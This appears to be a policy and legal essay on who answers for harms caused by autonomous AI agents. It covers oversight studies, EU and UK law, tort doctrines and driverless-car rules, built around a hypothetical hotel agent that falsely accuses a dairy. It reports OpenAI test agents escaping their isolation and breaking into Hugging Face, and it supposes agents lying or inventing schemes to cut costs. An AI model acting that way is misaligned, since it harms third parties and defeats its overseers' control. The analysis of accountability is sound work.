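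*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that works through websites, as the hotel's agent might. The agent lists its steps, saves screenshots and asks for approval before doing anything irreversible. In the first of three studies, 12 employees of a technology company used it for several tasks, including calculating how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at that question produced a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find a child's price and estimated it instead, and only three of the six participants noticed. One participant saw that the agent was not using the official website but decided to trust it anyway.

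The next study compared different ways of summarising the agent's work. People identified 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The comparison is rough because the two designs came with different tasks. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. In the last study, a new display built around the checklist helped 12 people find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy, and those who missed errors were more confident than before. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that summaries of an agent's plans and actions create "an illusion of accountability".

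Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that some software developers take a similar shortcut at work. Because an agent's code is difficult to review, they treat its test results as a guarantee that the code is correct.

None of the people in these experiments faced serious consequences, and they might have checked more carefully if they had expected to answer for a mistake. Newer agents also make fewer errors than some of those in the studies. But the experiments contained unusually many errors, which should have made people more suspicious. The careful hotel's agent makes one false claim in 40,000 emails, and the research behind the NTSB's conclusion suggests that such rare failures are the hardest to notice.

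An email about a failed hygiene inspection would look to the clerk like ordinary business correspondence. To discover the lie, the clerk would have to look up the dairy's inspection record. If the hotel gave the clerk access to those records, time to check them and permission to hold up an order, premise 4 would be true of the clerk, and it would be fitting to blame the clerk for approving the lie without checking. A clerk who had only an "approve" button could foresee little more than the sleeping manager could, but the hotel could still tell the dairy that a human had checked everything.

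Ben Green made this criticism of oversight rules in 2022, before agents like the hotel's existed. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask of them. As a result, Green argued, the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable and let agencies and vendors shift responsibility to frontline staff. Green proposed that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned form of oversight works. This would put the burden first on the institution that chose the algorithm, and only then on any individual overseer.

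### Delegation and dishonesty

A supervisor may also prefer not to look closely. The hotel's manager asked for low costs and might be happier not knowing how the agent achieved them.

Nils Köbis and colleagues tested this temptation in a study published in *Nature* in 2025. Participants saw the result of a die roll and earned more money for reporting a higher number, so they could profit by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others had a machine do it. One group of delegators wrote rules for what the machine should report for each roll. Another chose examples of honest or dishonest reporting for the machine to learn from. A third only set a goal, on a scale from maximum accuracy to maximum profit.

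More people asked for a lie when they could do so less explicitly. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, compared with about 75% when they gave explicit rules, about half when they gave training examples, and between 12% and 16% when they gave a goal.

This supports the worry that delegation weakens people's sense of responsibility. Someone who sets the scale to "profit" can benefit from cheating without writing down a false number, which probably makes the cheating feel less like their own. The hotel manager also set a goal, to keep costs down, and left the agent to decide how to meet it.

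The experiment compared kinds of instruction, not kinds of review, so it does not show that supervision would solve the problem. The dishonest people were also the ones in charge, and if they had been asked to approve each report, many might have approved the lies that earned them money. A clerk whose bonus depended on cheap milk might do the same. The difference between rules and goals suggests that the hotel could instead require its manager to state in writing what the agent may say about other businesses. That might restore some of the manager's sense of responsibility, though people who wrote rules still cheated more than people who reported for themselves. The manager would write the rule before the agent started work, and nobody would have to watch the agent afterwards.

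### What European law asks of overseers

The best-known legal duties of human oversight are in the European Union's AI Act and apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment and credit scoring. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on automated output, as Ghanem (2026) notes in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*.

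Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A clerk with no training and no power to delay an order would not meet this standard. Deployers must also monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk.

Amendments adopted in 2026 postponed these duties from August of that year to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other European safety laws cover. Buying milk is not a high-risk use, so neither article would apply to the hotel's agent even after those dates.

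The EU AI Act does not generally require a human to approve each action. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Elsewhere, Article 14 requires oversight in proportion to a system's risks, autonomy and context. The Act therefore treats greater autonomy as a reason for better oversight, but sets no limit on how autonomous a system may be.

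### Approving, stopping and answering

"Human in the loop" can mean someone who approves each of an agent's actions, someone who can stop the agent, or someone who answers for what it does. Ghanem similarly distinguishes an operator, who approves or performs individual actions; a supervisor, who sets limits in advance and can halt the system; and an "accountable owner", who decides how much autonomy to allow and answers for the results. At the hotel, the clerk could be the operator, a duty manager with an off switch the supervisor, and the director the accountable owner.

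Ghanem's accountable owner answers for outcomes at every level of autonomy, even the highest, where people learn what the system did only afterwards or not at all. So the director could give the dairy its explanation, correction and compensation without having approved the false email.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions over several days, and that no human directed each one. But OpenAI had told the system to pursue advanced hacking, had weakened its tendency to refuse such requests, and had relied on containment that failed. OpenAI can explain and change those decisions, even though nobody there approved the 17,600 actions.

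DeBardeleben also gives the best reason to be uneasy about dropping human approval. An employee who is tempted to cut a corner knows they may lose their job for it, and this influences their decision. An agent has no career to lose, so the consequences fall on the people and organisations around it. A defender of premise 4 could reply that requiring human approval brings someone with something to lose into the decision. This helps when the approver understands the action and has time to refuse it. Otherwise, the approver risks dismissal for a choice they can do little about. DeBardeleben's own remedy is to turn the firm's liability into controls that apply before the agent acts, including independent monitoring and review of actions that are consequential or hard to undo.

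Ghanem, too, would keep human approval for some actions, chiefly those that could do severe or irreversible harm, if there is time for an informed decision. When there are many reversible actions, Ghanem expects checking a sample afterwards to catch more errors than approving each one, but nobody has tested this. Such rules might require the hotel's agent to ask before accusing another business but let it order milk without asking. They limit particular actions because of the harm those actions could do, and the hotel would remain answerable for the agent's other actions.

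The power to stop an agent is more closely tied to accountability for it. The hotel could pay the dairy without being able to switch the agent off, but it could not credibly promise that the false claims would end. To make that promise, the hotel only needs to be able to shut the agent down or change its instructions once it learns of the harm, even if nobody stops the agent during the night.

A named person can still become a moral crumple zone. Naming the night clerk as the agent's accountable owner would bring the dairy no closer to a remedy. Ghanem requires the owner to have real authority over the system, along with the information, competence and time to use it. By that standard, the owner for most harms would be the hotel itself, acting through a director who can spend its money and change how it uses the agent. The dairy could then hold the hotel to account whether or not a clerk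 had approved the email.

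## Liability for what nobody foresaw or controlled

If the hotel refuses to compensate the dairy, the dairy can sue. Some claims succeed only if the harm was foreseeable, but others do not require this, and courts enforced them long before AI agents existed. For example, when a delivery driver carelessly runs someone over, the employer has to pay even if it chose and trained the driver well and could not have stopped the accident. Firms regularly pay for harms they could neither foresee nor control, so premise 2 is false as a statement about liability. But the rules that make them pay developed around employees, animals and factory goods, and not all of them extend to software agents.

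### What the dairy would have to prove

Parties who have no contract with each other usually sue for negligence. According to Solicitors Journal, the claimant generally has to show that the defendant owed it a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure foreseeably caused its loss. The duty of care is harder to establish when the loss is purely financial, as the dairy's is. Apart from that, the dairy would have a strong case against the reckless hotel, which turned off its filter despite a warning and two complaints. Against the careful hotel, it could easily show that a false claim was foreseeable, because the hotel had measured how often one would occur, but it would still have to name a reasonable precaution that the hotel had neglected. It would probably lose against the hotel whose agent invented the scheme with the cancelled orders, because nobody could have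 suggested a precaution at the time.

Negligence thus preserves a weak form of premise 2. The defendant must have been able to foresee the general kind of harm and take reasonable precautions against it, but need not have controlled the agent when the harm occurred. For example, a manager who was asleep when the agent caused harm may have been careless the afternoon before.

The dairy might struggle to prove even a good case, because the hotel and the developer hold the records and the agent's behaviour is hard to reconstruct. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) argues that lawyers exaggerate how new this problem is. In medical malpractice cases, courts already have to decide whether better treatment would have saved a patient who might have died anyway. Herbosch concludes that tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs, needs targeted changes for AI agents rather than replacement.

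Under strict liability, a defendant is liable even if they took reasonable care. Traditionally, a tiger's keeper is liable for the injuries it causes, however strong the cage, while a dog's owner is liable only if they were careless or knew the dog was dangerous. Solicitors Journal reports that some commentators extend this analogy to AI, comparing predictable tools to dogs and treating highly autonomous agents with broad permissions as closer to tigers. Under a strict rule, the dairy would have to prove only that the hotel ran the agent and that the agent's email caused its loss.

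No general rule of this kind covers purchasing agents. In May 2026, a Singapore government agency published a discussion paper that considered strict liability as one possible response but reached no firm conclusion. Under strict liability, careful and careless firms pay the same for each accident, but careful firms pay less in total because they have fewer accidents. This answers the common objection that strict liability treats the two alike.

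Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for its driver's carelessness. If a human buyer had lied to the wholesalers to get a discount for the hotel, the dairy would generally have to prove that the buyer did wrong and that the wrong was closely connected with the buyer's job. The hotel would then owe compensation even though it had done nothing wrong itself. But the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal practitioners and academics, concluded in a non-binding statement of July 2026 that the traditional doctrines are difficult to apply to AI systems, which are not legal persons. An employer can still be vicariously liable for the way a human employee uses AI, but the dairy would then need to find an employee who had done wrong, and the careful hotel may have none.

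When an agent replaces the hotel's buyer, the dairy may therefore lose its simplest claim against the hotel as well as a person to blame. A legislature could restore that claim by making firms liable for their agents as they are for their staff. The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis has proposed a model of corporate liability along these lines.

Joint liability helps the dairy when the hotel and the developer are both liable, on any ground. Under the traditional rule, the dairy can collect the whole sum from either firm, which can then recover a share from the other. California keeps this rule for economic losses such as lost sales, but divides liability for pain and distress according to fault. The dairy would still have to prove that each firm it sued was liable, but not how much each had contributed. This becomes more useful as more firms and agents take part in a task.

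### Defective software in European law

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), treats software as a product and the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put it into national law.

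The victim has to prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred, and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must take into account any ability the product has to keep learning after it is sold. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. Under that principle, it would do little to help Matthias's lift company to blame its customer's half-hour wait on what the system had learned since installation.

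Several presumptions ease the victim's burden of proof. Courts must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence after a court orders it to, if the product does not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the damage suffered, or if it obviously malfunctions in ordinary use. If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, courts must presume that the defect caused the damage. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the victim need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

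An AI developer's main defence is to prove that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under its control. This resembles premise 2, but the test is what anyone could have discovered, so the developer's own ignorance is no defence. Control also lasts longer for software than for a candle, because a developer that keeps updating its agent may remain in control of it for years. Once one hotel has publicised the scheme with the cancelled orders, the developer could hardly call that behaviour undiscoverable. Member states may also withdraw the defence, within limits. A manufacturer can also argue that the defect arose only after the sale, but not if the defect came from software, updates or missing safety updates within its control.

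None of this would help the dairy. Only human beings can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. The directive excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes, data used for professional purposes, and damage to the defective product itself. Its preamble excludes purely financial loss as a ground for liability. A customer who got food poisoning at an agent-run café like Andon Labs's would be in a much better position if a defect in the agent had led to the bad food. The customer would claim against the agent's developer, because the directive makes manufacturers and certain others in the supply chain liable, but not a business that merely uses the product.

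In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. If a victim proved that a firm had breached a relevant duty of care, courts would, under certain conditions, have presumed that the breach caused the AI system's output. They could also have ordered firms to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive might have helped businesses like the dairy where national law already allowed them to claim, but they would still have had to prove fault. European victims with purely financial losses now depend on national rules, which differ considerably.

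### An excuse that California has barred

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added section 1714.46 to the state's *Civil Code*. Since 1 January 2026, that section has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The rule covers both the hotel and the developer.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, found no case in which a defendant had succeeded with this excuse. TechNet, a technology trade group, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill because they feared that courts would also refuse to hear evidence about causation, foreseeability or the fault of others. The legislature then added a clause that expressly allows such evidence.

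Under California's AB 316, the hotel could not defend itself by saying that the agent, not the hotel, wrote to the wholesalers. It could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the scheme with the cancelled orders, or that the developer's model was to blame. The dairy would still have to prove every element of its claim. The law therefore prevents a firm from using autonomy alone as a defense, but it does not make a careful firm pay for a harm that nobody could foresee.

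The committee's example of the excuse was *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a British Columbia tribunal decided in 2024. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the airline's chatbot told him that he could buy a full-price ticket and apply for a bereavement discount afterwards. Air Canada then refused the discount because its policy required passengers to apply before travelling. The tribunal found that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The damages were 650.88 Canadian dollars, or 812.02 with interest and fees (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*).

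In the passage that Low (2024) quotes in *Re*, the tribunal wrote that Air Canada was "in effect" suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. Many accounts attribute that description to the airline itself. The tribunal called the suggestion remarkable, treated the chatbot as simply part of the website, and added that the airline had not explained why it should escape liability.

*Moffatt* is a weaker precedent for agents than its fame suggests. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, calls it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. It also rests on negligence, so a more careful airline might have won. This kind of claim requires the claimant to have relied on the false statement. Moffatt had, but the dairy never received the email about its hygiene that the wholesalers relied on.

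### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows how these rules apply when an agent causes much more serious harm than misquoting a fare. OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test with reduced safeguards and were supposed to work separately, without internet access. Some got around both restrictions and entered Hugging Face's systems, where they obtained credentials and some private data.

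Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI traced the activity to its own models on 20 July and disclosed its role the next day (OpenAI, 2026). It then worked with Hugging Face on the investigation, gave it access to models for its defence, and notified the owners of other accounts that OpenAI's models had used. OpenAI also isolated the main model involved and delayed some of its training runs.

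OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026) contains admissions that would be useful to a claimant's lawyers. OpenAI wrote that the incident "should never have occurred". An internal team had noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who responded to a related failure in early July did not know how significant this was. OpenAI fixed part of the problem and restarted the tests. It already had software that checks models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but had not applied it to these tests. The current version of that software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

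Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that monitors OpenAI's obligations to its charitable mission, argues that the break-in was foreseeable and avoidable. It points out that on 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that the test did not have to stop. If Hugging Face sued, it could choose among several theories of liability.

| Legal theory | What Hugging Face would have to prove | How well it fits |
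|---|---|---|
| Negligence | OpenAI owed it a duty and failed to take reasonable care, which caused a foreseeable loss | Well, because of the early warnings and the missing monitoring |
| Unlawful computer access | OpenAI knowingly entered its systems, or caused others to, without permission | Uncertainly, because nothing public shows that an employee intended the break-in |
| Strict liability for dangerous activities | The test was exceptionally dangerous even with reasonable care | Uncertainly, because the harm was to data and not to people or physical property |
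| Vicarious liability | An OpenAI employee did wrong in the course of their work | Well for careless staff, but poorly for the agents themselves |
| Product liability | A defective product caused the damage | Poorly, because OpenAI never released the main model |

Hugging Face had not sued by early October, but a legal non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in a California court on 29 September. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST wants no damages but asks for an order forbidding OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorisation, directly or through agents. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

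LASST faces two obstacles that Hugging Face would not. It relies on California's unfair competition law, which requires it to show that it was injured itself. The injury it alleges is that its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public. It also cites AB 316, but that law concerns AI that allegedly harmed "the plaintiff". OpenAI could reply that its agents harmed Hugging Face, and that LASST chose how to spend its time.

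The claim of unlawful access also depends on knowledge. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports LASST's allegation that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". Some of the agents had written that their conduct was unauthorised or unethical, but courts ordinarily look for a company's knowledge in its people, so these statements may not count as OpenAI's knowledge. AB 316 removes a defence but does not establish knowledge or willful blindness. The late-May warning therefore matters to this claim as well as to negligence, because a human had seen it.

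### When reasonable care would not have been enough

A negligence rule can leave victims to bear their own losses, even though it looks sufficient on the facts of the break-in. Suppose OpenAI had monitored every test and acted on the first warning, and the agents had still escaped through a flaw nobody knew about. Hugging Face would then find it very hard to show a lack of care. It would have to bear the cost of an intrusion it did nothing to invite, by agents that OpenAI was testing for its own purposes.

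This part of the example is realistic, because the agents used previously unknown flaws to escape and OpenAI had tested the barriers around them. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, the lawyer Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care in using agents cannot eliminate the risk to third parties.

Hugging Face could reply that running the test at all was careless. The claim would then rest on an earlier decision, like blaming an epileptic driver for choosing to drive. But developers need to know what their models can do before releasing them, so a court might well find that a carefully run test was reasonable. Negligence law would then leave the remaining loss with the victim.

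Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives, exists for such cases. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, applies it to an activity that is not in common use and creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Few firms test hacking agents with reduced safeguards, so the first condition is easy to meet. The second is harder to meet because the harm must be physical and the agents took data. The risk must also be foreseeable, though the particular accident need not be. OpenAI has called the break-in a "warning shot", so the next firm whose agents escape a test can hardly claim that nobody knew of the risk.

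The case for extending strict liability is stronger here than for the hotel. OpenAI chose to run the test, benefited from it, and was the only party able to decide how much protection to buy. Hugging Face could improve its own defences but could not make OpenAI's test safer. By contrast, purchasing agents are becoming common, and their ordinary mistakes do not resemble an explosion.

*When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds that essential gaps remain in liability for AI agents, "especially for AI model developers". In the dairy case, the developer might escape liability. Its contract with the hotel may limit what it owes the hotel, and it has no contract with the dairy. European product law would not cover the dairy's loss. AB 316 allows the developer to argue that the hotel gave bad instructions or supervised carelessly.

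It is also unclear in American law whether an AI model is a product. Strict product liability generally does not apply to services, ideas or information. A George Mason University (2026) presentation explains that this question was important in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a chatbot and the suicide of a 14-year-old user. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let the mother's product claims continue to the extent that they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas it expressed. A court could treat an email that falsely accuses a dairy as either a defect or an expressed idea.

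Even if the model is a product, liability depends heavily on the type of defect. American courts usually apply strict liability to manufacturing defects, in which an item departs from its intended design. To prove a design defect, the victim often has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer, which comes close to proving negligence. Herbosch proposes classifying inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. That would make it much easier to hold developers liable for some failures, though the intended design of a training set is not obvious.

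These gaps matter because the developer is often the only firm that can correct the model. If 1,000 hotels each expect one false claim every 400 nights, no hotel expects to cause much harm, but the developer can be almost certain of causing some harm every week. Still, the gaps concern which of two existing firms should pay, so they don't imply that nobody would be liable for the agent's autonomy. Legislators can decide which firm pays without deciding how autonomous the agent may be.

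### Liability as a price

A firm that has to pay for whatever harm its agent causes has a reason to limit the agent's autonomy, even if nobody tells it to. How tight that limit is depends on how safe the agent is.

Suppose the hotel's agent earns the hotel €100,000 a year when it works unsupervised, and causes expected harm of €60,000. Expected harm is the sum of each possible accident's cost multiplied by its probability. With supervision, the agent earns only €50,000, because the hotel has to pay supervisors and loses some good deals while waiting for them, but expected harm falls to €5,000.

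| How the agent works | Earnings | Expected harm | Left after paying for all harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Supervised | 50 | 5 | 45 |
| Unsupervised, with a safer model | 100 | 40 | 60 |

A hotel that pays for none of the harm expects to keep 100 if it runs the agent unsupervised and 50 if it supervises, so it runs the agent unsupervised. A hotel that pays for all of the harm expects to keep 40 without supervision and 45 with it, so it supervises. If a better model then reduces the expected harm of unsupervised work to 40, this hotel expects to keep 60 without supervision and still 45 with it, so it stops supervising. It switches when the expected harm of unsupervised work falls below 55, because at 55 both arrangements leave it with 45.

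Before the improvement, a law requiring supervision would have the same effect as the price. Afterwards, it would keep the supervisors in place, leaving the hotel and its victims together worse off by 15 a year. Legislators could amend the law, but they would first have to learn that agents had become safer and agree on what to do, whereas the hotel has its own accident records and a reason to read them.

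Negligence can lead to the same decisions about supervision as strict liability. With the original model, supervision costs 50 in earnings and prevents 55 of harm, so a court that weighs costs against benefits would call it careless not to supervise. With the safer model, supervision still costs 50 but prevents only 35 of harm, so working without it is reasonable. The victims bear the remaining 40 of harm under negligence, whereas the hotel bears it under strict liability.

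The liability rule also affects which firms use agents at all. Suppose a small guesthouse could earn only 30 from the safer agent and would cause the same expected harm of 40. Supervision would cost more than the harm it prevented, so the guesthouse would not be negligent if it ran the agent unsupervised. It would do so, because it would gain 30, even though the overall result would be a loss of 10. If it had to pay for the harm however careful it was, it would not use the agent.

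Liability gives the firm enough reason to supervise the agent only if the firm expects to pay for nearly all of the harm. With the original model, let *f* be the fraction it pays. The hotel supervises if 50 − 5*f* is more than 100 − 60*f*, which means *f* must be above 10/11, or about 91%. If one victim in five never discovers who caused the loss, the hotel pays for roughly 80% of the harm and runs the agent unsupervised. A firm may also pay too small a fraction because it lacks the money or because the law does not compensate that kind of loss.

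Some people will object that putting a price on harm lets a firm harm others whenever it is profitable. This is tolerable for lost milk, because money can replace most of what the dairy lost, but not for deaths. Governments already combine liability with safety rules for medicines and aircraft. The rules can forbid particular dangers however profitable they are, and liability gives firms a reason to reduce dangers the rules don't cover.

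### What damages do not reach

Premise 2 fits criminal law best. Serious crimes usually require intention, knowledge or at least recklessness, and an agent's owner may have had none of these. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a dispute about automated trades at roughly 250 times the market price, most of the judges in Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer knew when he wrote the program. That was a contract case about software that followed fixed rules. No programmer decided in advance what the hotel's agent would say about the dairy, so the same approach may find nobody with the relevant knowledge. If a manager chose a vague goal in the hope that the agent would lie, the manager's own state of mind might be enough. If nobody had the required state of mind, a criminal conviction would be unjust, but the civil claims would remain available.

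The rule against recovering purely financial loss is a more serious problem for the dairy. In negligence cases, English and American courts generally refuse to compensate strangers for financial losses that do not follow from an injury or damage to their property. Otherwise, someone whose carelessness closed a road could be liable to every business along it. The dairy's milk was good when it left the farm, and the dairy poured it away because the wholesalers had stopped buying.

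The dairy's best claim may therefore be defamation, which protects reputation. In England, a company generally doesn't have to prove that the publisher knew the statement was false, but it must show that the statement caused or was likely to cause serious financial loss. American law usually requires proof that the publisher was at least negligent about whether the statement was true. The dairy would also have to persuade the court that the hotel published what its agent wrote. A court seems likely to accept this for an email from the hotel's own account, but the question remains largely untested.

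A defamation claim over the scheme with the cancelled orders would fail, because the agent made no false statement about the dairy. Most other claims that protect businesses from such treatment require an intention to harm or deceive. If a human buyer had invented the scheme, the buyer might have had that intention, and the hotel might have been liable for the buyer's conduct. But if the hotel was careful and no court treats the agent as having intentions, the dairy could lose weeks of sales and have no claim against anyone. Greater autonomy makes this gap in liability more likely. Legislators could close it by making a firm liable for its agent's conduct whenever it would have been liable for the same conduct by an employee.

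Diffuse harms escape damages for a different reason, which is that few victims lose enough to hire a lawyer. If agents at thousands of hotels each waste a few minutes of a wholesaler's time with invented emergencies, the total cost may be large even though most wholesalers lose little. Combining claims in a class action can help when the losses are similar and somebody can identify the agents' owners. Public authorities can act even if no single victim has lost enough to sue. In June 2026, the Florida Attorney General filed a complaint against OpenAI based on consumer protection law and public nuisance, a doctrine about harm to the community at large, asking a court to order changes to the company's practices. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for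 breaking their obligations under the AI Act.

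## Driverless cars: full autonomy with a firm named in advance

The hotel and its software supplier might argue for years over which of them owes the dairy money, because no law made either of them responsible before the agent started work. Laws on driverless cars settle much of this question in advance. They allow a car to drive among pedestrians with nobody watching each manoeuvre, provided that a particular firm has already taken responsibility for it.

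### The British scheme

The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* sets out the most complete scheme of this kind. Under the Act, a vehicle travels autonomously only if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. A software agent is unsupervised in nearly the same sense, so the Act permits what a ceiling on autonomy would forbid.

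The government may authorise a vehicle that can drive itself safely and legally in specified places and conditions. Ministers must draw up safety principles intended to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers".

Every authorised vehicle must at all times have an authorised self-driving entity, the firm with general responsibility for keeping the vehicle fit to drive itself. The firm must be reputable, financially sound and competent, and a public register lists its name. Where nobody in the vehicle is in charge, as in a robotaxi, the government can also license an operator with general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during the journey.

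This division would suit the hotel and its supplier. The developer resembles the self-driving entity because it can correct the model, while the hotel resembles the operator because it can see what the agent did last night. If an operator's breach of its duties was the sole cause of a traffic infraction, the government cannot penalise the self-driving entity for it.

The Act also protects the person in the driver's seat, whom it calls the user-in-charge. While the car drives itself, that person commits no offence through the way it drives, even if it runs a red light. Some cars will be able to signal that the user must take over, but they must allow enough time for this and deal safely with a user who does not respond. Users are still liable for their own condition, such as being drunk, and for careless driving after taking over. The immunity would not have covered the safety driver in the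 Tempe crash, because a car that needs somebody to watch it cannot pass the Act's test.

### What the named firm has to do

The named firm has to explain itself when the government asks. Officials can demand documents and require the firm to produce staff for questioning, including people who work abroad. Destroying evidence to mislead officials is a crime.

The government can act against the self-driving entity whenever its car commits an infraction, without proving that anyone was careless. It can order the firm to prevent similar infractions, fine it, or suspend the car's authorisation. It can also issue a redress notice, which orders the firm to put right or compensate for any loss, damage, inconvenience or annoyance that road users have suffered. A similar notice could help the dairy, since it might order the hotel to write to every wholesaler and withdraw the false claim.

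The heaviest penalties are for dishonesty about safety. Giving the government false safety information, or withholding information it has required, can lead to up to five years in prison. The maximum rises to 14 years if the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk of a certain kind of incident, and an incident of that kind then kills or seriously injures someone. A firm may have to nominate an individual responsible for its information. That person must consent to the role, and is also guilty if the firm withholds or falsifies information, unless they prove they took all reasonable precautions. The Act therefore attaches criminal blame to what people tell the regulator, which they can foresee and control, and makes the firm answer for the driving itself.

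One rule for driverless cars would be hard to apply to software agents. To decide whether a car has committed an infraction, officials ask whether a human driver would have committed an offence by doing the same thing, and they must assume that they can prove nothing about the driver's state of mind. This works on roads because running a red light is an offence whatever the driver was thinking. Many commercial wrongs, including the scheme with the cancelled orders, depend on intention, so a law for purchasing agents that copied the rule would probably miss them.

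Most of the scheme was not yet in force on 12 June 2026, including the user's immunity and the provisions on authorisation, operators, investigations and sanctions. *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* (Wright, Argo and Machin, 2025) reports that the government aims to implement the Act in 2027. A separate permit system for automated passenger services started on 15 May 2026 but, according to Digital Policy Alert, without the section on civil sanctions for breaking its rules.

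### The insurer pays first

An older law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, deals with compensation. Simmons & Simmons' *Liability to Licensing* (2026) confirms that the Act is already in force. It applies to vehicles that the government has recognised as able to drive themselves. If such a vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the victim. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer.

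The victim has to show that the car caused the accident, but not that anyone was careless or that the software was defective. An insurer is much better placed than the victim to argue about software, because it has lawyers and experts and sees many similar accidents. The victim does not have to wait for that dispute to be settled. If the victim was partly at fault, for instance by stepping into the road without looking, the insurer pays less.

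The law covers only death, injury and damage to property. If legislators copied it for software agents without extending it to financial losses, the dairy would receive no compensation for its lost sales.

### A traffic stop with nobody to ticket

California has more experience with driverless cars than Britain does. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs most of them. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, near San Francisco, stopped a Waymo car that had made an illegal U-turn in front of them. They could not write a ticket, because California's rules for moving violations were written for human drivers. The police knew that Waymo ran the car but had no procedure for holding the company to account.

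The state had already passed a law to fix this, and the new procedure began on 1 July 2026. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) explains it in a memo, *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026). An officer who sees a violation can tell the car's remote operator that a notice is coming, then leaves it with the registration papers in the car. The company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer believed the car's driving put people at risk. A company that misses the deadline may lose its permit.

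The DMV then investigates and decides what the company must correct. It can ask for video of the incident and data on the car's speed, braking and steering. If the company cannot correct the problem, the DMV may restrict, suspend or revoke its permit, according to The Washington Times (2026).

This fix is incomplete. A background paper for a State Assembly hearing, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), notes that the notice carries no specified penalty, whereas a human driver pays a fine and eventually loses their licence. The police do not have to send the DMV a copy, and the paper finds no clear way for the police to check that the company has sent one. The procedure therefore relies on the company to report itself, although the threat to its permit gives it a strong reason to.

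The new rules also make companies easier to reach. During a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Dispatchers called the company 31 times to have cars moved, and one dispatcher was on hold for 53 minutes. Since July 2026, companies have had to answer emergency officials within 30 seconds, using staff who know what the car is doing. Remote staff must also be able to immobilise a car, though they do not approve each turn.

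### Waymo loses the freeways

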